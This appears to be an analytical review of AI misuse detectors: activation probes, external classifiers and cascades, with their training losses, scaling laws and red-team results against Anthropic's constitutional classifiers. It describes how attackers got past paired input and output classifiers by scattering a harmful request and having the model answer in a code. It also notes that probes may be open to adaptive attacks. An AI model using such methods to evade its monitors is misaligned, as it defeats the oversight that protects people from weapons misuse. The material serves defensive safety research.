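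The second change is to give each token's loss a weight that depends on its smoothed score:

w_t = e^(z̄_t / τ) / (sum of e^(z̄_k / τ) over all tokens k)

L = sum over t of w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

The weights are calculated with a softmax, whose temperature τ controls how strongly it favours high scores. With τ near 0, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token, and with a very large τ, all tokens count equally. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1. The weights always add up to 1, so a long conversation counts as much as a short one. In the 2025 loss, which is a plain sum, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a hundred times as many terms as an answer of ten.

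### A worked example

Suppose a conversation's three smoothed scores are −3, −2 and 3. At a temperature of 1, the last token gets about 99% of the weight.

| | Smoothed score | Softmax weight | Loss if the conversation is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | −3 | 0.2% | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| Second token | −2 | 0.7% | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| Third token | 3 | 99.1% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
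| Total with equal weights | | | 1.74 | 1.07 |
| Total with softmax weights | | | 0.07 | 3.02 |

If the conversation is harmful, the probe has scored it as a streaming detector should, with low scores for the opening and a high score for the end. Equal weights still produce a loss of 1.74, nearly all of it from the opening. Training would therefore raise the opening's scores, along with those of similar openings in harmless conversations. The softmax weights reduce the loss to 0.07, so the probe can keep giving the opening low scores.

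If the conversation is harmless, the last token's score is a false alarm that would stop the answer. With equal weights, averaging in the two correct scores keeps the loss at only 1.07. The softmax weights raise it to 3.02, so training pushes the probe harder to avoid even one confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

The size of the correction to each score shows the same thing. With the weights held fixed, it is:

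w_t · (p_t − y)

In the harmful case, equal weights push the first token's score up with a strength of 0.32, about 20 times the push on the last token. The softmax weights reduce the push on the first token to 0.002. In the harmless case, they increase the downward push on the false alarm from 0.32 to 0.94.

The weights have to favour high scores. If they depended only on a score's distance from zero, the first token, which is confidently scored as harmless, would get as much weight as the last one. The loss in the harmful case would then be 1.64, almost as high as with equal weights.

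The effect weakens in longer conversations. If 999 tokens score −3 and one scores 3, the high-scoring token gets 29% of the weight at a temperature of 1, compared with 0.1% under equal weights. The other 71% goes to the low-scoring tokens, so in a harmful conversation the loss would again push up the scores of harmless text. At a temperature of 0.5, the high-scoring token would get 99%. Cunningham and colleagues published no comparison of temperatures and cut their test conversations to 20,000 tokens, so their results give little guidance for inputs of a million tokens.

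How well the weighting works also depends on the scores. Early in training the scores are all similar, so the loss weights tokens almost equally. Later, the highest-scoring tokens get the most weight, whether or not they contain the harm. If the probe has learned to give high scores to a word like "explosive", harmful conversations that contain the word will reinforce the mistake. Only harmless conversations that contain it will correct the mistake, so the training data still needs these hard negatives.

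Changing a score also changes the weights, which creates a subtler problem. In the harmless example, the probe could lower its loss slightly by raising the second token's score, which would take weight away from the false alarm. Training does push that score up, but with a strength of only 0.02, compared with 0.97 for the push that lowers the false alarm. The probes in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, which apply the softmax within each labelled chunk, avoid this by treating the weights as constants when training computes its corrections.

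### How much the changes helped

Cunningham and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together. Their probes read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, and the test set had about 7,000 conversations in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed conversations to the training data. Every version had the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, so no version could score better simply by flagging more conversations.

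The probe with neither smoothing nor softmax weighting had the highest attack success rate. Each change alone lowered the rate, and the two together gave the lowest, about 1.4%. The researchers don't print values for the other bars in the chart, but its scale is marked up to 10%, which suggests that the probe with neither change let through several times as many attacks as the probe with both. Judging by the scales of the charts, the two changes together had a larger effect than reading fewer layers, an architectural change.

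In the appendix, the new smoothed softmax loss beat two losses based on the running maximum. One used the running maximum from the start of training. The other switched to it gradually, as the 2025 classifier did, but over all of training instead of the first three-quarters. The researchers point out that a maximum corrects only one token at a time, which can make training harder. Another possible reason is that the running maximum still applies the harmful label to a harmless opening.

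In tests of windows from 1 to 64 tokens, performance was best at around 16 and worse at both extremes, probably because a short window doesn't smooth out stray tokens and a long one averages a brief harmful passage with the harmless text around it.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* extends the idea behind smoothing. Its probe requires several high-scoring windows before it flags a conversation, and also controls how much scores vary between segments. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 35.55% more harmful conversations than strong streaming probes. This supports the view that isolated keywords cause many false alarms. However, the new rule changes how the probe works in use as well as how it learns, so the gain is not due to the loss alone.

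Cunningham and colleagues' comparison is limited because it used attacks fixed in advance, which nobody had adapted to any of these probes. The researchers also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the conversation at any point, which they note may make the attack success rate look too low. The softmax loss does little to train the probe to flag harm early, because one high score at the end of a harmful passage lowers the loss about as much as one at the beginning. Testing the probe on cut-off answers, as in the 2025 check, would show whether it raises the alarm in time.

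### Weighting scores instead of losses

McKenzie and colleagues had already used a softmax in one of their probes, but in a different place. Their "softmax probe" uses the weights to average the scores themselves, and then computes a single loss from the result:

z = w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ + … + w_n·z_n

L = BCE(y, σ(z))

With the scores and weights from the worked example, the average score is 2.95. The loss is 0.05 if the conversation is harmful and 3.00 if it is harmless, almost the same as with weighted losses. The methods differ more when the weight is spread out. In the harmful version of the 1,000-token conversation, the average score is −1.27 and the loss is 1.52, compared with 2.19 for weighted losses.

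The two probes differ more after training. McKenzie and colleagues' probe still uses the softmax in deployment to produce one score for a whole conversation. Cunningham and colleagues use the softmax only to compute the loss, and their finished probe compares each smoothed score with the threshold as the model generates its answer. Under the rule that architecture is whatever changes the computation in deployment, the softmax is part of the architecture of McKenzie and colleagues' probe but a training choice for Cunningham and colleagues.

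### When training and use combine scores differently

Developers can train a probe with one pooling rule and deploy it with another. Kramár and colleagues tested several such combinations with their Gemini probes, which detect cyberattack requests. The table gives results in per cent for probes with ten scorers, the separate sets of weights whose outputs each probe adds up.

| Pooling in training | Pooling in use | Ordinary short requests flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged | Long attacks missed | Story attacks missed | Overall error |
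|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.88 | 43.39 | 3.53 |
| Attention | Maximum | 1.88 | 43.97 | 0.0 | 3.94 | 21.93 |
| Maximum | Maximum | 0.3 | 7.76 | 0.4 | 44.78 | 5.35 |
| Rolling window | Rolling window | 0.7 | 1.23 | 3.03 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
| Rolling window | Maximum | 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.73 | 22.97 | 2.50 |

When both probes used the maximum rule in deployment, the overall error was 21.93% for the probe trained with attention pooling and 5.35% for the one trained with the maximum rule. The two probes perform the same computation, so the difference comes from training.

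A small example shows how the mismatch causes false alarms. Suppose a harmless text has two tokens. The first scores −4 with an attention value of 5, and the second scores 6 with an attention value of 0. Attention pooling gives the second token only 0.7% of the weight, so the combined score is −3.93 and the probe correctly passes the text. Training hardly corrects the score of 6, because it has almost no effect on the loss. If the developer then switches to the maximum rule, which ignores the attention weights, the text scores 6 and triggers a false alarm. A probe trained with the maximum rule would have had a loss of about 6 on this text, and training would have lowered the score.

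The gap in overall error probably exaggerates the damage, though, because under the maximum rule the attention-trained probe flagged more attacks as well as more harmless conversations. It raised false alarms on 70% of harmless multi-turn security conversations, compared with 3% for the probe trained with the maximum rule, but it missed only 3% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 31%. A higher threshold would have reduced its false alarms but caused it to miss more attacks.

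Using the same rule in training and deployment is also neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. The probe trained with a rolling window did about as well when switched to the maximum rule in deployment. An average over ten neighbouring tokens is close to a maximum over single tokens, so training had left few stray scores uncorrected. With 20 scorers instead of ten, the same switch raised the overall error from 2.74% to 4.50%. The highest error, 38.14%, came from a probe with 20 scorers that used the maximum rule in both training and deployment. Results under the maximum rule also varied widely between random seeds, so small differences among these probes mean little.

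The study's tests on standard classification tasks use AUROC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold. When Kramár and colleagues switched probes trained with a rolling window to the maximum rule, the median AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.976 with ten scorers and from 0.978 to 0.970 with 20. The mismatch therefore made the probes only slightly worse at separating the two classes in these tasks.

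Cunningham and colleagues train their probe with a 16-token window but deploy it with a running average. They never tried training with the running average, and the probe still worked well. In the Gemini study, the linear probe that switched from mean pooling to a running average flagged 13.55% of long harmless inputs. With half the weight on the newest token, a stray score of 8 among scores of −1 would raise the running average to 3.5, whereas the average over a 16-token window would be −0.44. Training with smoothed scores may also have helped the Cunningham probe handle the switch, but the two probes differ in training data, monitored model and the number of layers they read, so the comparison cannot establish why their results differed.

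## Number of labels, model size and detector type: what can be traded for what

A developer who wants a probe to make fewer errors can label more examples, probe a larger model or use another type of probe. Wu and Wei measured how far each can replace the others by fitting scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a probe's error from the size of the monitored model and the number of labels. There is less evidence on external classifiers, and most of it comes from curves that Anthropic published without the underlying numbers.

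### Six harder datasets

The 26 existing public datasets that Wu and Wei tried were little help. They could check 14 for telltale words, and on all 14, a model that only counts words and word pairs had an AUROC of at least 0.70. On seven, a probe reached 0.90 with just 32 labels. A probe stops improving early on such data because the test is easy, so its learning curve is a poor guide to harder tasks.

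The researchers therefore built six datasets with up to a million training labels each, all made of minimal pairs.

| Dataset | What the probe has to detect |
|---|---|
| Truth | A false statement of fact |
| Sycophancy | An assistant agreeing with a user's false claim |
| Policy violation | Content that breaks the policy clause shown with it |
| General harm | A harmful request |
| Jailbreak | A harmful request inside one of 261 known disguises |
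| Prompt injection | A harmful request hidden in data an AI agent reads, such as an email |

The experiments used probes trained on 20 base models, which are language models before any chat training. The models came from five families and had between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. For each model, probes were trained on ten dataset sizes, from 32 to a million labels, with three random seeds per size.

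The comparison used two types of probe. The last-token probe reads one layer at the last token of the prompt. The all-layer probe, a design from Cunningham and colleagues, reads every layer at every token and uses the highest smoothed score. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

The measure of error is 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 0.

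### Model size sets the floor

With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error falls as the monitored model grows:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

The error is A × N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the error for a model with one billion parameters, and α sets how quickly the error falls as the model grows. For truth judgement on the Qwen2.5 family, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22, so doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86. Halving the error would take a model about 23 times as large.

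The same formula fitted the other families and tasks, but with very different constants. On truth judgement, doubling the model size cut the error by 24% for Qwen3.5 and 7% for Ministral-3. The smallest α for an all-layer probe was 0.04, for policy violations on Gemma-4, where doubling the size removes less than 3% of the error. The formula fitted the policy task less closely than the others, and Wu and Wei suspect noisy labels are the reason.

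N is the size of the monitored model, which a safety team rarely chooses. Most teams would therefore use the size law to predict how well they can monitor the next model.

The usefulness of a model's activations also depends on how long the model was trained, as well as its size. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the last-token probe's error fell from 0.286 on a version from early in training to 0.111 on the finished base model. Using the finished 32-billion-parameter version lowered the error only to 0.072. Here, training the monitored model for longer helped the probe more than making the model over four times larger.

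### More labels bring the error down to the floor

For the all-layer probe, the second law adds the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D·√N)

With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. As labels accumulate, the fraction shrinks towards 0 and the error approaches the floor E(N). The constant B, which is 3,400 for truth judgement on Qwen2.5, sets how many labels this takes.

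For a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,000 labels, the calculation is:

E(7) = 0.15 · 7^(−0.22) = 0.098

B / (B + D·√N) = 3,400 / (3,400 + 1,000 · √7) = 0.56

E(7, 1,000) = 0.098 + 0.402 · 0.56 = 0.32

The table gives the predicted errors for three sizes.

| Monitored model | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 100,000 labels | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
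| 7 billion | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 72 billion | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The first few thousand labels help most. On the 7-billion-parameter model, going from 100,000 labels to a million would lower the error by only about 0.005.

The fraction depends on labels and size only through D·√N, so a model four times larger needs half as many labels to cover the same share of the distance to its floor, which is also lower. According to the formula, 1,000 labels on the 72-billion-parameter model achieve the same result as about 4,700 on the 7-billion-parameter one. More labels can make up for the smaller model's size only until its probe nears its floor of 0.098, which the larger model reaches with about 4,100 labels.

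These predictions are rough in the middle of the curve. The formula predicts that the 7-billion-parameter model needs about 3,800 labels to reach an error of 0.20, but it needed 6,200. The 72-billion-parameter model did better than predicted, reaching an error of 0.15 with 790 labels. Across all the Qwen2.5 measurements on this task, the predicted error was typically off by 0.030, and at most by 0.115.

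The number of labels needed depended even more on the task. The next table gives the number measured for reaching an error of 0.10 with the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5. A dash means that a million labels were not enough.

| Task | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 560,000 | 920 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | – | 3,000 | 780 |
| Prompt injection | – | 8,200 | 1,300 |
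| Policy violation | – | 220,000 | 88,000 |
| Truth | – | – | 2,900 |
| Jailbreak | – | – | 20,000 |

The jailbreak dataset contains mostly the same requests as the general-harm dataset, but disguised. On the largest model, the disguises raised the number of labels needed to reach the target from 120 to 20,000. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe never reached the target on disguised requests, even though its training data included the disguises.

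### Why the better probe depends on the number of labels

On truth judgement with Qwen2.5, the last-token probe did better than the all-layer probe at every model size when labels were scarce. With 32 labels on the 72-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.28 higher. The all-layer probe overtook it at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher on the smallest model, but less than 0.005 higher on the two largest.

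The last-token probe learns faster at first and more slowly later. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it covered half the distance to its floor with about 100 labels, compared with 2,100 for the all-layer probe. To describe its slower finish, Wu and Wei add a constant g:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B^g / (B^g + (D·√N)^g)

For the all-layer probe, g is 1, which gives the earlier formula. For the last-token probe on Qwen2.5, g is 0.61. With 100 times the labels needed to get halfway, the all-layer probe has 1% of the distance left and the last-token probe has 6%.

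A likely reason is that the last token already contains the model's summary of the prompt. A probe that reads only this token has little to learn. The all-layer probe has to learn which of many layers and tokens matter, and it can easily learn the wrong ones from a few examples. With enough examples, it can use information that the last token lacks.

A narrower experiment supports this explanation. The researchers used a probe that read a single layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, and changed only how it combined tokens. With 100 labels, using only the last token gave an error 0.057 lower than learning a weight for each of the last 64 positions. With 10,000 labels, the learned weights gave an error 0.040 lower than the last token alone.

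A probe with more weights doesn't always need more labels, though. The all-layer probe has 30 times as many weights on the 72-billion-parameter model as on the smallest model, yet it needs only about 240 labels to get halfway to its floor, compared with 8,200 on the smallest. The larger model's activations seem to make the task so much easier that the extra weights do little harm.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that their probe did best when it read all layers, but they had a large supply of synthetic examples. A team with only a few hundred labels for a new kind of harm might do better with a last-token probe.

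### How well the laws predict

Wu and Wei tested the laws by fitting them to the smaller models in a family and predicting the error of the next size up. At the largest number of labels, the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest fitted models came within 0.02 in 54% of cases. Over whole learning curves, only 47% of the laws' predictions were within 0.02. Being off by 0.02 matters more for good probes, since it is a third of the total error for a probe with an error of 0.06.

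Neighbouring model sizes often give similar results, so the researchers also tried assuming that the next model's probe would have the same error as the current one. This prediction was within 25% of the measured error in 49% of cases, compared with 72% for the size law.

The laws were more useful for choosing a probe. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they predicted that the all-layer probe would overtake the last-token probe at 9,300 labels, and it did so at 9,100. Across 200 randomly drawn combinations of model and number of labels, using the laws to choose gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time. Always using the all-layer probe did so 61% of the time. When the laws led to the wrong choice, the extra error averaged 0.006.

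They also chose correctly between more labels and a larger model in 33 of 45 cases. The researchers kept only cases where one option needed at least twice as much computation as the other to process the training examples, so closer choices would probably be harder. They measured this computation as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of labels. This measure leaves out the price of the labels and the cost of running the larger model for every customer, which would usually matter more to a company.

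### What the tests leave out

Nobody tested these probes against attacks adapted to them. The jailbreak test contains new requests but the same 261 ways of disguising them as the training data, and the prompt-injection test likewise reuses its 65 training templates. Only the truth and sycophancy tests cover whole types of fact absent from the training data, such as who is married to whom.

The laws therefore mostly describe the effect of adding labeled examples similar to the test data. A probe can reach its floor on familiar data and still fail on inputs disguised in an unfamiliar way, and the laws do not predict how badly. They also do not cover very long inputs, because the all-layer probe's examples are capped at 512 tokens.

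The main results are for base models, but companies deploy models that have been trained further. Wu and Wei also applied the last-token probe to the chat versions of Qwen2.5. In all 56 comparisons, the error was lower than the laws fitted to the base models predicted, by 0.084 on average. A team would therefore need to refit the constants on the kind of model it monitors.

Relying on AUROC is a further limitation, because a production system uses one strict threshold. The researchers refitted the laws to the share of harmful items missed at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, and the fits were about as close as before. However, they measured those false-positive rates on the datasets' own harmless examples, not on real traffic. An automatic check also flagged 5.26% of the pairs in the general-harm dataset as possibly mislabelled. The researchers left these pairs in, and any errors among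 them could distort the measured miss rate at a strict threshold.

### Scaling curves for external classifiers

Sharma and colleagues had earlier published three curves showing the share of harmful items that Anthropic's external classifiers caught at a fixed false-positive rate.

When classifiers were fine-tuned from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, with the same amount of training data, the larger ones consistently caught more. For classifiers that read requests, increasing size also narrowed the gap in detection between familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks. Size here means the size of the classifier, not of the model it monitors.

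Claude 3.5 Haiku became substantially more robust when fine-tuned on larger parts of its training set. Using more augmentations, which are ways of altering each example, also generally helped, even though the classifiers in that comparison used only a quarter of the training text. Variety therefore seems to have value beyond the number of examples.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a prompted classifier, also generally did better with more labelled examples in its prompt. But each example makes the prompt longer, so this approach soon becomes impractical.

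In these curves, the classifiers that read answers did better on the supposedly unfamiliar jailbreaks than on the familiar ones. The unfamiliar jailbreaks disguised the requests in new ways, but the answers were not necessarily unusual. The researchers also suspect that these jailbreaks made the model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

The researchers describe the directions of the curves but do not give their values. They also varied one factor at a time, so the curves cannot show how many extra examples would make up for halving the classifier's size.

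### When more data stops helping

Cunningham and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result for a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. They trained it on about a quarter of their data and found that using more did not improve it. They do not publish a learning curve or the size of the dataset.

Both results can be true because the detectors learn differently. Fine-tuning can change how an external classifier processes text, so the classifier may keep learning from new examples. A linear probe can only reweight activations the monitored model has already computed, so it reaches a limit sooner.

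The label law would also predict an early plateau if Claude Sonnet 4 is large. With the constants for truth judgement on Qwen2.5, increasing the number of labels from 25,000 to 100,000 lowers the error by 0.04 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.005 for one with 72 billion. These figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic has not published Claude Sonnet 4's size and the task was different.

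Once a probe has been trained on enough examples from one synthetic pipeline, more of them may add little, but new kinds of examples can still help. Kramár and colleagues' Gemini probe missed 88% of long attacks when trained on short inputs and about 1% when its training data included long ones. The label law does not describe this change because it applies only to a fixed mixture of examples.

These explanations are plausible but untested. The clearest test would be to train a probe and an external classifier on increasing amounts of the same data, then evaluate both on familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

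Performance can also plateau at a later stage of a detector. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes a classifier that detects harm from changes in a probe's score over time. Its performance rose steeply with the first few thousand training examples and was almost flat after that. The probe was trained separately, so this result shows only that the added classifier needs little data.

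### Studies that vary the data and the detector together

No published study appears to have trained several types of safety classifier on several mixtures of data and compared them all on the same tests. Such a study would show whether a better dataset helps every detector or only some. The Gemini study comes close, but lacks results for a rolling-window probe trained on long inputs.

The closest work to a full comparison is on deception probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) varies four choices together: the pair of instructions (one honest, one deceptive) used to produce the training examples, the set of facts in those examples, the tokens the probe uses, and the layer it reads. It then uses an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explains.

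| Choice | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

A second analysis gave 71.0% for the instruction pair and 5.8% for the layer. This is strong evidence that one training choice can matter far more than several architectural ones. But the shares depend on the options tested, and the instructions would look more important if some pairs were very poor or the layers were all similar. The comparison also leaves out larger architectural changes, such as replacing the probe with an external classifier.

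*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) compares training sources for external classifiers at several model sizes. Combining the sources gave the best result at every size on a measure that excludes one domain. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), which also studies external classifiers, varies both training and architecture. It trains each of three types of language model on the same 127,465 examples, either on the verdict alone or on written reasoning followed by the verdict. Outside safety classification, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests 21 methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs on each of 56 trained models, and finds that a method's performance depends on how the model was trained.

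*Latent Undertow* compares several probe designs on Llama-3.1-8B, holding out each of 29 datasets in turn for testing. Accuracy varied far more between the held-out datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30, than between designs. When the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, the standard deviation was about 0.01. Designs with more capacity did better on average, but the best design changed from one dataset to another. On a set of attacks against AI agents, for example, the linear probe caught the most and a maximum-pooling probe the least. Some datasets are therefore much harder for a probe that has never seen them, but the comparison doesn't measure how much a better training mixture would help.

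## Changing the design while keeping the training data

The strongest evidence that architecture matters comes from Anthropic's second generation of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses the synthetic-data method of Sharma and colleagues but changes the detectors' inputs and how the detectors work together. Human attackers, who adapted after each failure, tested four complete systems. Two things limit the comparison: the attackers found few serious weaknesses in any system, and some steps between systems changed the base model or the loss as well as the design.

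### Reading the request and the answer together

Anthropic's earlier design paired an input classifier with an output classifier, and attackers could exploit weaknesses in both at once. They scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, then had the model reassemble the request and answer in a code that could be understood only by reading the request too.

An exchange classifier replaces the pair. It scores the request first. As the model writes its answer, the classifier scores the answer in batches of tokens, together with the request. The system stores its computation for the request so it doesn't have to repeat it for every batch.

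Cunningham and colleagues found that their input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, also worked well on whole exchanges, so they used it for those without further training. Their comparison therefore changes the design while keeping the training nearly constant, which few comparisons of architecture do.

The design should help for two reasons. A coded answer is easier to recognise next to the request that defines the code. Also, when a model reassembles a scattered request, the start of its answer often resembles a cipher. The input classifier had already learned to flag ciphers, but the old design never let it check answers for them, so the benefit depended partly on earlier training choices.

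### How strong the red-team result is

Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

The older design had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries (18.7 per million), and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000 (8.8 per million). Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the participants' estimates. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, after 100 hours.

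In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, the company says the change cut successful jailbreaks by more than half. But such small counts could easily differ by this much through luck. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and every query were independent, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 226/921 chance, or 24.5%, of turning up in the exchange classifier's test. The chance of finding two or fewer there is:

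P(X ≤ 2) = 0.755¹⁵ + 15 · 0.245 · 0.755¹⁴ + 105 · 0.245² · 0.755¹³

= 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 = 0.25

If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still do at least this well about one time in four. The 95% interval for its vulnerability rate runs from about one-twentieth to about twice the older design's rate. The real uncertainty is larger, because one person may send thousands of queries while refining a single idea.

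The number of queries also depends partly on the classifier. To exclude people using the free access for other purposes, the researchers counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A stricter classifier would put more users above 5% and so lower its vulnerability rate.

The two designs also protected different models: the older design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. The researchers think this mattered little because the classifiers provide most of the protection. In the 2025 tests by Sharma and colleagues, Claude without classifiers blocked only 14% of the automated jailbreak attempts. But that model was older, and Opus 4 might refuse more often or be better at following disguised instructions.

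The older design's answer classifier was smaller than Haiku 3.5, so the new design both used a larger model to classify answers and gave that model the request as well. Together, these changes increased compute by 50%. Both are architectural, but the test can't show how much each contributed. Testing an answer-only classifier of the same size as the exchange classifier would have separated their effects.

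### Reading more of the monitored model

Cunningham and colleagues also varied how many of the monitored model's layers a probe reads. Their best probe, which let through about 1.4% of a fixed set of jailbreaks, reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. Probes that read every second or every fourth layer did worse. The paper gives no exact values for those two, but the chart's scale suggests the gaps were about a percentage point at most. All three probes monitored the same model and were compared at the same refusal rate on the same test, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between the complete systems.

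In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared a wider range of designs by training detectors on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. Besides probes and external classifiers, they built a hybrid that uses the monitored model's computation up to the last layer and then runs a separately trained copy of that layer.

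The table ranks the detectors from best to worst by a version of AUROC restricted to false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Some of the compute figures are illustrative because the true ones are confidential.

| Detector | Compute, as a share of the monitored model's |
|---|---|
| External classifier as large as the monitored model | 100% |
| One retrained layer, about level with the large external classifier | 4.25% |
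| Large external classifier | 25% |
| Medium external classifier | 9% |
| Probe with a running average, about level with a probe that reads an added question | 0.1% (3% with the question) |
| Small external classifier | 2% |
| Extra-small external classifier | 0.6% |
| Probe with a plain average | 0.1% |

The two averaging probes were trained identically and differ only in how they combine tokens at inference, yet one did better than the small external classifier and the other did worse than the extra-small one. This difference is therefore purely architectural, and it fits the earlier evidence that a plain average dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt.

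The hybrid's result depends more on its base model. Its loss on familiar validation data was clearly higher than that of fully trained classifiers with equal test performance. The researchers infer that a larger base model generalises better to unfamiliar prompts, even when training changes only one layer. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement.

None of the attackers in this test had targeted these detectors. The human-written prompts came from people attacking other Claude models. An attack aimed at the detectors themselves could change the ranking. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that probes might be more vulnerable to such an attack than external classifiers, partly because a probe is built into the model under attack.

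### Cascades

If the two stages of a cascade cost C₁ and C₂ per item, and the first stage passes on a share f of harmless traffic, the cost per item is:

C = C₁ + f · C₂

Anthropic's first cascade used two exchange classifiers. The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage used most of that. The final system used a probe, which takes almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, bringing the total down to about 0.055. This explains the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report between their two cascades.

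The first cascade also used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but much of this saving came from switching to newer base models and improving the software that runs them. The new second-stage classifier alone cut compute threefold.

When the first stage can only dismiss items or send them to the second stage, an attack succeeds if it gets past either one. If the first stage catches 99% of attacks, the second catches 95% and their misses are independent, the cascade catches 94%. The developer therefore sets a low threshold for the first stage. Anthropic chose one that sent the vast majority of the attacks in its internal test sets to the second stage.

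A cascade can still be more accurate than its best stage. It blocks a harmless request only if both stages flag it, so the first stage removes some of the second's false alarms. The developer can then lower the second stage's threshold and catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues often saw a small gain in accuracy, which they attribute to the stages making different errors. They warn that the gain might disappear under attack, because a prompt that gets past the weaker stage never reaches the stronger one.

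Human attackers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to Anthropic's first cascade, or 8.8 per million. The rate was the same for the exchange classifier alone. No participant in the bounty programme found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Kramár and colleagues tested a more flexible cascade at Google DeepMind, in which the probe can also flag a request by itself. It uses two thresholds:

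- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the request passes.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the request.
- If the score is in between, a prompted Gemini model decides.

When the probe passed about 8% of items to the language model, the combination had a lower overall error than either one alone. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Past a certain point, sending more items to the language model raised the error again, so on this test the probe was more accurate than the language model on the items the probe scored most confidently.

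The error bars are wide, and most of them overlap. The researchers also varied the thresholds on the test data, so the best setting may look slightly better than it would on new data. The Gemini models in these cascades had no training for the task, so any benefit from combining them with the probe came from the design.

### Joining a probe with an external classifier

A system can also run two detectors on the same conversation and average their raw scores. Cunningham and colleagues tried this with a weight α:

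z = α · z₁ + (1 − α) · z₂

The researchers combined the all-layer probe with the external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. On about 7,000 red-team conversations, this pair let through fewer attacks than either detector alone. It also clearly beat a pair of external classifiers, even though that pair needs more compute. They chose each pair's weighting, α, on the test set, which inflates the pairs' results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

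Averaging two detectors' scores helps most when the detectors make different errors. Suppose each detector misses 2% of attacks at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and the scores for harmful and harmless items follow bell curves of the same width. At the same false-positive rate, the average misses 1.4% of attacks if the detectors' scores have a correlation of 0.9 within each group, but only 0.05% if the correlation is 0.3, because the two detectors seldom both give the same attack an unusually low score.

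Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's ranking of the attacks matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than the two external classifiers' rankings matched each other, although all three detectors had learned from the same kind of data. This is probably because the probe and the external classifiers read different signals. An external classifier has to work out the meaning of a disguised text by itself, and a disguise that confuses one may well confuse another. The probe reads the activations of the model that is answering. That model has to interpret the disguise to give a useful answer, so its activations may reveal a meaning that the external classifiers missed.

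The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, perhaps because it can only reweight the monitored model's activations.

The experiment doesn't prove that the type of signal caused the difference. The probe used Claude Sonnet 4's activations, while the external classifiers came from other models, so any two detectors based on such different models might have disagreed as much. An external classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 would have been a useful control.

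Two other studies give reasons for caution. Both use a standard formula for the chance that two detectors miss the same item, where p₁ and p₂ are their miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

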